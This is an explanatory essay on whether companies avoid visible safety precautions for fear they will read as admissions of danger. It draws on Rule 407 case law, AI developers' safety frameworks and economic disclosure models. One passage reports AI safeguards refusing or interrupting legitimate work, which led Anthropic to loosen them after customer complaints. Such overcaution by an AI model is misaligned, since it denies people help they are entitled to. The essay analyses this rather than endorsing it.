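# Do companies avoid visible safety precautions because these look like admissions of danger?

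## How a safety measure can count against the company that takes it

When a company makes its product safer, outsiders may take the change as evidence that the product was dangerous. Judges have dealt with this problem since at least the 1860s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because they publicly announce danger levels, restrict releases and postpone training. People still disagree about whether fear of giving this impression leads companies to skip precautions or take them quietly, and about how much it matters compared with more ordinary reasons such as cost.

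After a worker's sleeve catches in a machine's exposed rotating part, the maker might design a guard. The law firm Rudman Winchell gives almost the same example in a note on changes after accidents. The firm praises the correction of dangerous conditions but advises defendants to consider how a change may affect their liability for the earlier injury. A jury that learns of the guard may ask why the maker did not fit it sooner. A safety inspector may ask about the unguarded machines still in use, and a buyer comparing two models may decide that the one with the guard is the dangerous one. Each would be drawing an inference of danger, which means concluding from a maker's precaution that its product is dangerous.

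A repair made after an injury does not prove that the product was at fault. The committee that drafted *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the American rule on such repairs, pointed out that a repair is just as consistent with a pure accident, or with carelessness by the victim, as with a fault in the product. In law, an admission is a party's own statement used against it. Most of the argument about precautions uses the word more loosely, for any act that others treat as conceding a danger.

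### Lawsuits, regulation and sales claims

In a lawsuit, the effect of a precaution depends on what the plaintiff (the injured person who is suing) has to prove. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the plaintiff wants to show that the maker knew of the danger and could have dealt with it. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff only has to show that a defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was. VCU Pressbooks' *Product Liability*, a textbook chapter, explains that some products carry a risk even when the maker is careful, and that injured users should have some way to seek compensation. Its example is ladders, which most people use without trouble but which are involved in about 130,000 injuries a year that need emergency treatment. A claim of failure to warn alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of.

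The guard can help a plaintiff under any of these theories, as evidence that the maker knew of the hazard, that a safer design was possible, or that earlier buyers deserved a warning. Plaintiffs seldom have to pick one theory. The Congressional Research Service (2014) cites an Iowa decision noting that the same facts often support claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty (a broken promise about the product). Evidence that the maker knew of the hazard costs it most when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, usually for knowingly or recklessly disregarding a danger.

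A precaution can also prompt regulation. An official who learns that a maker thinks a guard necessary can require it on every machine, or stop sales until the maker has fitted it. Among AI developers, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has given the clearest statement of a related worry. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, it warned that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", a passage Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the passage concerns what the company says and advocates, and a politician who dislikes its advocacy has not necessarily concluded that its product is dangerous. David Linthicum,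 a cloud-computing analyst, came closer to describing that conclusion when Fortune (2026) interviewed him in June during a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration. He argued that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest, and thought OpenAI might now think twice before shipping. This is one analyst's guess, and it concerns releasing products rather than taking precautions.

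A precaution can also contradict what the company has told its customers. After a fatal crash in San Diego, Toyota agreed in about September 2009 to recall eight American models in which a floor mat could trap the accelerator. Until January 2010 it assured customers that the recall had "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration. According to the statement of facts that the US Department of Justice later published, the recall left out three models with similar features and did nothing about a second fault, a pedal that could stick partway down. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Toyota cancelled a design change that would have dealt with the pedal, and the Department of Justice said in March 2014 that the company had taken steps to hide the fault from the federal car-safety regulator. Redesigning the pedal would have undermined the claim about the root cause. Fear of contradicting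 itself was probably not Toyota's only motive, though, since admitting the fault would also have meant paying for another recall.

AI developers face a milder version of the same conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. According to the Axios article *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were trying to persuade investors that growth would justify enormous spending, while also persuading governments that they were being prudent. Axios expected their public statements to swing between optimism and caution.

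### When the company acts, and who can see it

Lawyers call a repair, redesign or warning made after an injury, of a kind that would have made the injury less likely, a subsequent remedial measure. American federal courts generally do not admit such a measure as proof of fault. The protection starts only with the injury, however. Suppose the maker begins selling guarded machines in March, and in May an older, unguarded machine injures someone. The drafters' notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence put the March guard outside the exclusion, even though the maker introduced it after designing and building the older machine. A maker with foresight therefore gets less shelter from this particular rule than one who waits for an accident. (It may still do better overall, because there will be fewer injured people to sue it.)

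This matters for AI because developers often act against harms that have not yet happened. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. If a later model causes harm, the delay would not count as a subsequent remedial measure because it came before the harm.

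The delay is also a precaution that outsiders can see, like a warning label, a restricted release or a declared danger level. Other precautions, such as a stronger shaft inside the machine's housing or the removal of hazardous material from a model's training data, are invisible to most people but may still come to light in a lawsuit. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) expect courts in an AI injury case to consider a developer's actual practices, including those revealed only by an audit or a subpoena. A company can therefore hide a precaution from its customers more easily than from a plaintiff's lawyers. Managers who mainly fear buyers' reactions should take precautions quietly, but doing so gives less protection to those who mainly fear courts, and they have more reason to skip the precaution or to avoid writing down why they considered it.

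### How AI developers declare a danger

The maker of the machine can add a guard without announcing it, but leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangers they test for and what safeguards those dangers require. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks and which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. A separate document is the company's compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Anthropic reserves the voluntary policy for what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond legal requirements.

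Frameworks of this kind usually contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since revised that commitment. OpenAI said publicly in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers. When developers release a new model, they also publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

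In these documents the developer states the danger in writing, often before release, so they leave much less to inference than a guard does. But a dangerous ability is not in itself a defect. Under the definition that Open Casebook reproduces from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a product is defective if it departs from its intended design, if the design itself is defective, or if the instructions or warnings are inadequate. Products can injure people even when they work exactly as they should. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software may be one such product, and a plaintiff would still have to show what was wrong with its design, safeguards or warnings.

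Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. After that disclosure, the public learns little about the company's general view of AI from one more restricted release, but a court may learn a good deal about a specific weakness in a specific model. That kind of knowledge matters in a claim for negligence or failure to warn.

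### Other reasons a precaution may be missing

A company may leave out a precaution for at least four simpler reasons than fear of an admission, the most obvious being cost. Suppose guards would save the machine maker $500,000 in future injury claims but, by looking like an admission, would add $400,000 to what people hurt by older, unguarded machines recover. If fitting the guards costs $200,000, the maker loses $100,000 by doing it, but would gain $300,000 if nobody took the guards as an admission, so the fear decides the matter. If the guards cost $600,000, the maker leaves them off either way. With these invented figures, the fear changes the decision only when the guards cost between $100,000 and $500,000. A company may therefore sincerely worry about admissions even when the worry doesn't change what it does.

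Managers may also not believe in the danger. This can be hard to distinguish from fear, because people can avoid finding out about a danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara that identified "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident of 2011. A company that never tests for a problem has nothing to admit, and its managers can truthfully say they knew of none.

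A precaution can make a product slower or more annoying to use. When OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. The same week, Anthropic loosened safeguards after customers complained about refusals. It said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The complaints are enough to explain the change, and nothing in Axios's account suggests that Anthropic feared the safeguards would look like an admission of danger.

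Finally, if no competitor has the measure, managers may doubt that they need it or expect to lose business by adopting it alone. It is entirely plausible that managers reason this way, though it is a poor defense in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of duty, even though going without one was common practice, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

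### Evidence that could tell these reasons apart

Internal records are the most direct evidence, since managers sometimes write down why they rejected a measure, but they need careful reading. In one message, quoted by the Lincoln Daily News, a Toyota employee warned that "someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told". This is good evidence that the employee recognised the deception, but it does not explain why the company cancelled the new pedal. Records written after a disaster have a different weakness, because companies may find it easier to admit fear of lawsuits than incompetence. Such an account is more convincing when the company admits both, as TEPCO (2012), the operator of the Fukushima plant, did in a review that listed fear of litigation alongside complacency and excessive paperwork.

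If a company installed a safeguard only where customers could not see it, that would be stronger evidence than most statements that it fears seeming to admit danger. The company has paid for the safeguard and presumably believes in the danger, so neither cost nor disbelief can explain why it avoids the visible version. But secrecy can have innocent reasons, as when an AI developer hides how a filter works because users who understood it could get around it.

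A change in the law offers another test. If companies avoid precautions because courts may use them as evidence, a rule against that use should lead to more precautions. Companies that avoid them because of cost, or because they doubt the danger, should not change what they do. The test is clear only if the law doesn't also change liability for the injury itself. A reform that also reduces what injured people can recover gives companies less reason to be careful, and the two effects may cancel out. Manufacturers that sell one design across the United States may also ignore a change in a single state. Such data have been scarce. *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a teaching text on evidence law from Harvard Wiki, notes that neither side can offer data on whether the rule about later repairs affects what mass producers do.

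### When a precaution helps its maker

Companies can also have reasons to take visible precautions. A safety guard may reassure some buyers even if it worries others, and a maker that fits one voluntarily may persuade officials that a stricter rule is unnecessary. A company accused of carelessness can also cite the guard in its legal defence as evidence that it took care.

Kierans and colleagues make this argument about AI. They say voluntary standards already carry some legal force because American courts look to them when deciding what reasonable care requires. In one such standard, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that developers have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, and they argue that a developer without such a plan would be liable for damage caused by not having one. They also cite Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, attorneys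 and insurers in the nuclear field and found that thorough records of safety governance can reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. The argument draws on older industries, and its force for AI depends on courts accepting the analogy, but it at least makes omitting a precaution a risk in itself.

Anthropic's recent conduct fits this second incentive better than a simple fear of admissions. The company announced its training delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also tells investors that its structure is consistent with a commitment to AI safety. A company that sells itself partly on caution can benefit from being seen as careful, probably more than one that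 sells itself on speed or low prices.

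## What courts may infer from a safety measure

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a worker who sues in an American federal court generally cannot use a guard that the maker added after the accident to prove that a machine was defective. Nearly every state has a similar rule for at least some cases. The protection depends on when the maker acted and what the worker's lawyer wants to prove, and it does not cover most of the documents in which a company discusses danger.

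### How Rule 407 works

If a safety measure was taken after an injury and would have made that injury less likely, the plaintiff may not use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The word "measure" covers more than repairs. vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of an evidence textbook, lists new safety devices, revised warnings, changes in company rules, and firing or disciplining the employee who caused the accident.

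The drafters' first reason for the rule was that a repair is weak evidence of fault. They quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 denied that people must have been foolish in the past just "because the world gets wiser as it gets older". But they conceded that this reason was not enough to keep the evidence out, since a jury could still infer fault from a repair. They gave more weight to their second reason, the policy of encouraging people to make things safer, or at least not discouraging them. So the rule rests mainly on a prediction that people will be less willing to make a repair if it can count against them.

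A plaintiff can still use a later repair to show who controlled the hazard. In a 1964 case that the drafters cite, a plaintiff accused a road contractor of failing to put out warning signs. The court let the jury hear that the contractor had put signs there later, because this showed that it controlled that part of the road. A plaintiff can also use a repair to show that a precaution was feasible, as in a 1961 case where a court admitted evidence of the later redesign of an aircraft's alternator shaft. Finally, a plaintiff can use a repair to impeach a witness, which means to undermine the witness's credibility. If an engineer testifies that nobody could have made a machine safer, for example, the plaintiff may be able to ask about a guard that was added after the accident.

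A plaintiff can use a later safety measure to prove control or feasibility only if the defendant disputes that point. If a maker concedes that a guard was possible, the judge will therefore normally exclude evidence of the guard it later added. But the concession helps the plaintiff, because most American courts require a plaintiff who alleges a bad design to prove that a feasible alternative existed. Fielding (2009), in *Rhode Island's 407 Subsequent Remedial Measure Exception*, points out this requirement and argues that it contradicts Rule 407. That seems too strong, because the plaintiff can prove feasibility with an expert or a competitor's machine instead.

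Bernard Chao writes in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that plaintiffs' lawyers use the exceptions hoping jurors will draw the forbidden conclusion anyway. Chao and Santos (2019) tested whether mock jurors do so in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*.

Until 1997 the rule's text mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct. A plaintiff suing under strict liability does not have to prove either, so the federal appeals courts (circuits) disagreed about whether the rule applied. In a 1977 case that Fielding describes, a farmer's calves died after eating a protein supplement, and the manufacturer then warned customers about using it around the time they transported or vaccinated cattle. The Eighth Circuit let the jury see the warning. Most circuits would have excluded it, and the 1997 amendment adopted their view by adding product defects and missing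 warnings to the text. The amendment largely ended the dispute outside the Tenth Circuit, which Stephenson criticised in *Alone and Out of Excuses* for refusing to apply the rule to product liability at all.

Courts still disagree about whether a company's reason for taking a safety measure matters. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts two medical cases. In the first, a patient who wore a cooling device continuously after foot surgery lost most of a toe. The maker later changed the label to caution against using the device for more than twelve hours a day. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit excluded the new label from evidence, holding that the maker's motive was irrelevant. In the second case, about a hernia mesh, a federal judge in Ohio held in 2021 that a later measure must have some causal connection to the injury to be excluded. The judge reasoned that otherwise a change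 made ten years later could qualify for exclusion.

McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach because it lets juries hear more relevant evidence. But it gives less protection to a company that improves its product without an accident to prompt it, and it is hard to see why the law should treat that company worse than one that waited for a lawsuit.

### Where juries do hear about the repair

California's highest court made the best-known decision against excluding evidence of later repairs. Darrell Ault was riding in an International Harvester Scout when the vehicle fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. Ault blamed the aluminium gear box, while the company argued that the box had broken on impact. Three years later the company switched to malleable iron. The jury heard about the switch and awarded Ault $700,000.

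Justice Mosk (1974) upheld the award in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* California's rule covered only negligence and culpable conduct, and Mosk saw no good reason to extend it to strict liability. He thought the fear of discouraging repairs might be realistic for a landowner with unstable stairs. But he called it "manifestly unrealistic" to suppose that a company making tens of thousands of units would leave a defect in place merely to keep one piece of evidence from an earlier victim, since leaving it there would invite many more lawsuits and damage the company's public image.

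Justice Clark objected in his dissent that manufacturers change products for many reasons, including cost and appearance. Car makers alter hundreds of things in each year's model, and jurors who hear about only one change may treat it as decisive. This objection concerns the accuracy of verdicts, so it matters even if Mosk was right about what companies do.

Other states' rules vary. According to Fielding's 2009 survey, eleven states and Guam had adopted rules equivalent to the federal one. Connecticut and Missouri expressly allowed the evidence in strict liability cases, and Rhode Island has admitted it in every kind of case since 1987. Most of the rest had rules that mentioned only negligence, leaving judges to decide whether they also covered product liability. Committee comments published by the Minnesota Legislature cite a 1987 decision rejecting *Ault*. A company that sells nationally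 therefore can't know in advance which rule will apply to a redesign.

English courts adopted the exclusion in 1869, but a judge sitting without a jury now decides almost every English injury claim, so there is less reason to exclude evidence of a repair. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update came later, but a recall is one of the circumstances a court should consider in judging whether the product was defective.

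### What the rule leaves open

Rule 407's drafters chose not to cover precautions taken before the injury, which is probably the largest gap for a cautious company. A second gap is that courts generally do not treat reviews and studies made after an accident as remedial measures, according to the textbook section on vLex. McQuillan cites a 1989 decision about an air crash in Bali, in which the Ninth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not cover a report dated one day after the crash. So a manufacturer can keep the jury from hearing about a new guard, but the jury can still see the report explaining why the old machine was dangerous.

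Internal documents written before the injury can be worse for the maker. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, cites cases in which manufacturers' risk assessments served as evidence of hazards they knew or could have known about. It treats methods for training an AI to supervise its own safety as inherently involving such an assessment. If courts accept the comparison, the tests that AI developers run to find dangerous abilities could also become evidence of what the developers knew.

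Plaintiffs can make similar use of a company's published safety policy. Rule 407 covers a change in company rules made after an injury, but not a policy already in force when the injury happened, so a plaintiff can compare what the company promised with what it did. The rule also would not protect a company that loosened its policy, because the looser version would not have made an earlier injury less likely. Someone suing Anthropic over a catastrophic failure could try to show the jury both its earlier commitment to pause and the revised version.

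It is less clear how much weight a court would give such a policy. Kierans and colleagues expect courts to look to voluntary standards, and also rely on the commitments that AI developers have made themselves. They conclude that accepted practice includes keeping comprehensive records of testing and having a plan for halting risky systems, and suggest that many companies appear to fall short. But according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes involving AI agents, a developer that followed an industry standard and voluntary ethics guides would have a defence against a charge of recklessness.

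Both arguments can be right, because a written policy helps a company that follows it and hurts one that does not. Companies therefore have some incentive to promise little. But a weak policy offers only limited protection, because a court need not accept it as the measure of reasonable care.

Rule 407 does not require the defendant to have taken the safety measure, but the policy behind the rule has little force when somebody else makes the repair. The possibility that a new guard will be used as evidence against the manufacturer gives a customer no reason to leave it off. Courts have often admitted evidence of other people's repairs for that reason.

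Notifying customers of a defect can be legally riskier than quietly redesigning the product. Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove that the defect exists. Fielding found a similar exception in Maine. This comes close to penalising manufacturers for a visible precaution while protecting those that quietly redesign, though manufacturers often have a legal duty to notify customers regardless.

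The rule also governs only what a court may receive as evidence. During discovery, when the two sides exchange documents and testimony before trial, lawyers can demand relevant information even if a jury would never be allowed to see it. They may learn of the guard this way and then ask for the emails of the engineer who proposed it. Regulators and journalists can draw whatever conclusions they like from a repair, so Rule 407 does almost nothing for a company that mainly fears a recall order or a bad headline. Drug makers have a partial remedy for one such problem, since they may state that a side-effect report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

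### Liability for doing too little

Leaving out a precaution carries its own legal risk. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware without stopping, and each lost a barge in a gale. The masters of four other tows had taken shelter after hearing radio forecasts, but the radios on these two tugs were the masters' own and did not work. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could plausibly say that it had done what most of the industry did.

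In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but held that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. Where some operators had thought a device necessary, Hand wrote, "they were right, and the others too slack". One operator's precaution thus became evidence against a competitor. The same reasoning could apply to AI. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and a person harmed by another company's unrestricted model could ask why that company had not done the same. A developer that avoids a precaution because it might look like an admission could therefore still have a competitor's precaution used as evidence against it.

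Safeguards can also be essential to a developer's defence. If a user jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and causes harm with it, the developer may argue that the user, rather than the company, caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer might then have to prove that it had sufficient safeguards against jailbreaking, and that the defence should cover only sophisticated attempts. A developer that had left out those safeguards to avoid drawing attention to the problem would then struggle to use this defence.

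Makers that give no warning face similar pressure, because they can be sued for failure to warn. But a warning is often the cheapest precaution, and it does not always make the product much safer. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) predicts that AI companies facing negligence claims might spend money on standard warnings about trusting the model rather than on making it more accurate. Fear of liability would then lead companies to add a visible precaution of little value.

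For ordinary negligence, it can be enough that a reasonable maker would have noticed the danger, but a plaintiff who wants punitive damages usually has to prove that the maker knew of the danger and disregarded it. A memo warning of injuries helps to prove knowledge. Earlier accidents may too, and Mosk held them admissible for that purpose if the circumstances were similar and not too remote. A maker that acted on the memo has a good answer to the claim that it disregarded the danger.

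*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* notes that if liability requires recklessness, developers may avoid investigating what their models output or why. Ignorance is a less useful defence to negligence, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have investigated.

### The same guard before an injury, after it, and never

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the machine with the exposed rotating part writes a memo in February recommending a guard. In May an old, unguarded machine catches a worker's sleeve, and in September another injures a second worker. Both workers sue in a federal court that applies Rule 407.

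If the maker began fitting guards to new machines in March, and nobody has been caught in one of those machines since, both workers can probably still tell the jury about the guards, because the change came before either injury. They will say that the maker knew about the danger, had a solution and left the old machines as they were. The maker will reply that the old design was reasonable when it was sold and that the guard shows continuing care. This reply is much stronger if the maker also offered guards to existing customers.

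If the maker waited until June, the first worker can't use the guard to prove a defect, as long as the maker doesn't deny that guards were feasible. The second worker can, because the second injury came after the guard. So can anyone else later injured on an old machine. Neither worker needs the guard to prove that the maker knew of the hazard, since both have the February memo.

If the maker never adds a guard, neither worker can point to one on its machines. But the first worker can still cite the memo and perhaps a competitor's guarded model, and the second can also cite the May accident. A maker that did nothing after a written recommendation and then an injury is in the worst position of the three when a jury considers punitive damages.

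Fitting the guard early looks best in most versions of this example. But a maker with 50,000 old machines in use and few future sales has many potential plaintiffs who could cite the guard, and relatively few buyers whom it would protect. That gives the maker a reason to hesitate, which Rule 407 does little to remove.

### Does the rule lead to more repairs?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan examined the rule through conventional, behavioural and political economics in a 2010 *Columbia Law Review* article. In a passage that McQuillan quotes, Kahan set out the rule's premise, which is that without it "fear of enhanced liability" could deter a party from taking socially desirable precautions. The passage describes a possible incentive rather than a measured effect.

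No study seems to have measured whether excluding evidence of repairs leads people to make more of them. Fielding found none that compared what people do with and without the rule, and quoted Victor Schwartz, who complained in 1971 that no court or writer had produced data showing that it had led to a single repair. Differences between states would allow some comparisons. Kansas courts admitted evidence of repairs for about eighty years, until the legislature changed the rule in 1963. Maine admitted it from 1976 to 1995, and Rhode Island still does. A researcher could compare how often landlords in Rhode Island and Connecticut fix dangerous stairs after an accident. Landlords would make better subjects than manufacturers that sell nationwide, because those manufacturers face the rules of many states.

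Schwartz noted that no defendant in Kansas had produced evidence that admitting repairs as evidence in court discouraged repairs. This is only weak evidence against the premise, since individual defendants had little reason or ability to collect such data. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, a teaching text on evidence, adds that most people may not know the rule exists, in which case it can hardly affect what they do. It acknowledges that critics have no data to support this belief either.

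Without data, Mosk's distinction between the landowner and the mass producer is probably the best guide. The owner of one broken stair faces one serious claim and perhaps only a small chance of another accident, so the repair could cost more in court than it saves. A manufacturer with thousands of products still to sell usually has more to lose from future injuries, especially since the first accident will help later victims prove that it knew of the danger. But large companies have lawyers who know about Rule 407, so they are more likely than landowners to consider it when the choice is close.

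There is an argument for keeping the rule even if it never changes anyone's behaviour. Chao says its purpose is to prevent hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, from affecting how jurors judge a defendant. *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule* (Eberwine, 2005) also approaches the rule this way and proposes fixing the feasibility exception.

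AI developers fit Mosk's description of a mass producer in some respects, but the problem of old machines is different for software. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, leaving few copies in use without the new safeguard. Most people with a reason to cite the update would be those the model had already harmed, and Rule 407 protects best against their claims. A developer that lets people download its model has less control, because the old version may remain on their computers for years.

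## What economic models predict about hiding or showing precautions

Nobody has measured whether Rule 407 leads to more repairs, but economic models can show when a company would profit from hiding a precaution. Most of them deal with a slightly different choice, whether a seller that knows how dangerous its product is will tell buyers. They start from a result that seems to imply sellers will hide very little.

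### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose ten companies each sell a machine. The expected harm (the chance of an injury multiplied by its cost) runs from $10 for the safest machine to $100 for the most dangerous, in steps of $10. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it for free, while buyers know only the range. If all ten stay silent, buyers assume the average, $55, so the five companies below that figure gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies then rises to $80, so the companies at $60 and $70 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the maker of the most dangerous machine, which gains nothing by publishing, is left, and buyers therefore take silence as bad news. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman described it in a 1981 model of product quality.

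A precaution doesn't fit this model well because it can be good or bad news. When a machine has a guard, buyers who already knew about the hazard learn only that the machine is safer than it was, but buyers who had never thought about the hazard may mostly learn that the machine was dangerous enough to need a guard. Unravelling would still push companies to show their guards if buyers treated a missing guard as a warning sign, but buyers can do that only if they know the machine might need a guard.

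### When companies can stay silent

Disclosure can cost money. Levin, Peck and Ye give the example of drug makers, which spend heavily to prove to others that a drug is safe and effective, beyond what they spend to find out for themselves. If proof costs $12 per machine in the example above, the makers of the three most dangerous machines stay silent. Buyers assume that each of these machines has an expected harm of $90, so the company whose machine has an expected harm of $80 would have to spend $12 to lower that estimate by $10.

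Buyers may also be unsure whether a company knows how harmful its product is. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that every company starts out not knowing its product's expected harm and can pay to learn it. The cost varies between companies, and buyers can't see which ones have paid. Companies publish good news and keep quiet about bad news, so buyers can't tell a company that found bad news from one that never looked.

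A company publishes if its expected harm is below what buyers assume about silent companies. That assumption, *S*, has to satisfy

*S* = *q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *B*

where *q* is the share of silent companies that really know nothing, *A* is the average harm across all products, and *B* is the average harm among companies that are hiding a bad result. To put invented numbers on this, suppose harm is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 and half the companies have investigated. Then *S* is about $59, and every company that found a higher figure stays silent. Buyers think too well of those companies and too badly of the ignorant ones, whose products average $50. If nine companies in ten have investigated, *S* rises to about $76. Hiding therefore becomes harder as testing becomes routine.

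According to Polinsky and Shavell, *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published in 1985) examines the case in which testing is free. Buyers should then assume that a silent company tested its product and disliked the result, so unravelling returns. A law that made companies publish every result could weaken that suspicion, because buyers could take silence to mean that the company hadn't tested. Under such a law, a company that feared the result might prefer not to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, it would still take a free test, since even bad news helps it set a better price.

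Polinsky and Shavell find that, when tests cost money, companies investigate less if they have to disclose the results. They can't hide a bad result, and they lose less by not testing because buyers no longer suspect them of hiding something. Mandatory disclosure therefore gives buyers more of what companies know but gives companies less reason to find out, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, add that mandatory disclosure works less well when sellers know more than buyers even before investigating. That is probably common, since engineers often suspect a problem before anyone orders a test.

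Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that investors can sue for withholding unfavourable information. In the model, the threat of a lawsuit makes silence reassuring, so companies publish less good news. Companies might likewise show fewer of their precautions if buyers trusted the law to make them disclose every serious danger.

### Liability and the decision to find out

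In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability. Buyers expect full compensation for any injury, so they don't care how likely one is, and the company includes the expected compensation in its price. If buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals, the company has a reason to publish bad news, because it pays less compensation when users are careful. Both results depend on full compensation, which is hard to imagine for a death or a crippling injury. Under negligence, companies in the model never pay damages because they take reasonable care. They therefore have the same reasons to hide bad news as they would with no liability.

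Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability leads companies to learn about dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the answer as being that strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation and care, while a negligence rule may or may not, depending on details such as whether courts consider the decision not to investigate.

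Suppose a company thinks its product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $10m of harm, which a $3m safeguard would prevent. A $1m test would show which. If the company is strictly liable and doesn't test, its cheapest option is to fit the safeguard for $3m. Testing first costs $2.5m on average, because half the time it won't need the safeguard, so the company tests. But if courts make it pay only for dangers it knew about, the company can skip both the test and the safeguard and pay nothing.

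Insurance can give companies a reason not to find out how dangerous they are, even when the information is free. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, which assumes that companies dislike risk, an uninformed company can insure against both an accident and the chance that it is one of the dangerous companies. But if it investigates before buying insurance, it has to bear the second risk itself.

These models probably understate companies' reasons to avoid learning about dangers. They generally leave out punitive damages, and they don't include the possibility that a jury will treat a precaution as evidence about an earlier injury.

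### Price as a sign of safety

A company that hides a precaution may still get some credit for it through its price. Daughety and Reinganum (1995), in *Product Safety*, modelled a monopolist whose research determines how safe its product is. Buyers can't observe safety, so they try to infer it from the price. The model assumes that a safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer claims.

Suppose the dangerous version of a product is $5 cheaper to make than the safe one. If it adds only $3 in expected liability, it is still cheaper overall. The safe version's maker can then set itself apart by charging a high price, because it gives up less profit on each lost sale than the dangerous version's maker would. If the dangerous version adds $8 in expected liability, the safe version's maker should instead charge a low price and sell more, because liability would make those extra sales less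 profitable for the dangerous version's maker.

In the model in Daughety and Reinganum's January 1994 draft, products are on average less safe than they would be if buyers could observe safety directly. When liability is low, a company may reject a design because it is too safe and therefore too expensive. The signal works only if buyers know roughly what each version costs to make and how much liability it creates, and most buyers seem unlikely to know this.

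### When a visible safeguard doesn't pay

None of these models directly includes a safeguard that lowers sales because buyers can see it, but arithmetic shows how the lost sales can change a company's decision. Suppose a company with annual sales of $50m faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $100m of harm. A safeguard costing $0.2m a year would cut the chance to 1%. The company expects to pay for 60% of any harm, perhaps because some victims never sue.

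In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) judges precautions by adding their cost to the expected harm that remains. The safeguard is worthwhile by that standard because it reduces the total by $0.8m, from $2m to $1.2m. The company saves only $0.6m in expected liability, but after paying $0.2m for the safeguard it still gains $0.4m if nobody notices the precaution.

Suppose buyers do notice the safeguard, infer that the product is dangerous, and sales fall by 2%, or $1m. At a profit margin of 50%, the company loses $0.5m in profit. This leaves it $0.1m worse off than it would be without the safeguard, so it adds the safeguard only if it can do so secretly. It would add the safeguard openly if sales fell by less than 1.6%, or if they fell by the full 2% but it had to pay for more than 70% of the harm.

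A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. In this example, it halves the company's share of any harm to 30% if the company adopts the safeguard. Adopting then cuts the company's expected liability from $1.2m to $0.3m and leaves it $0.2m better off overall. Victims as a group also do slightly better, because their expected uncompensated harm falls from $0.8m to $0.7m. But anyone injured despite the safeguard recovers half as much.

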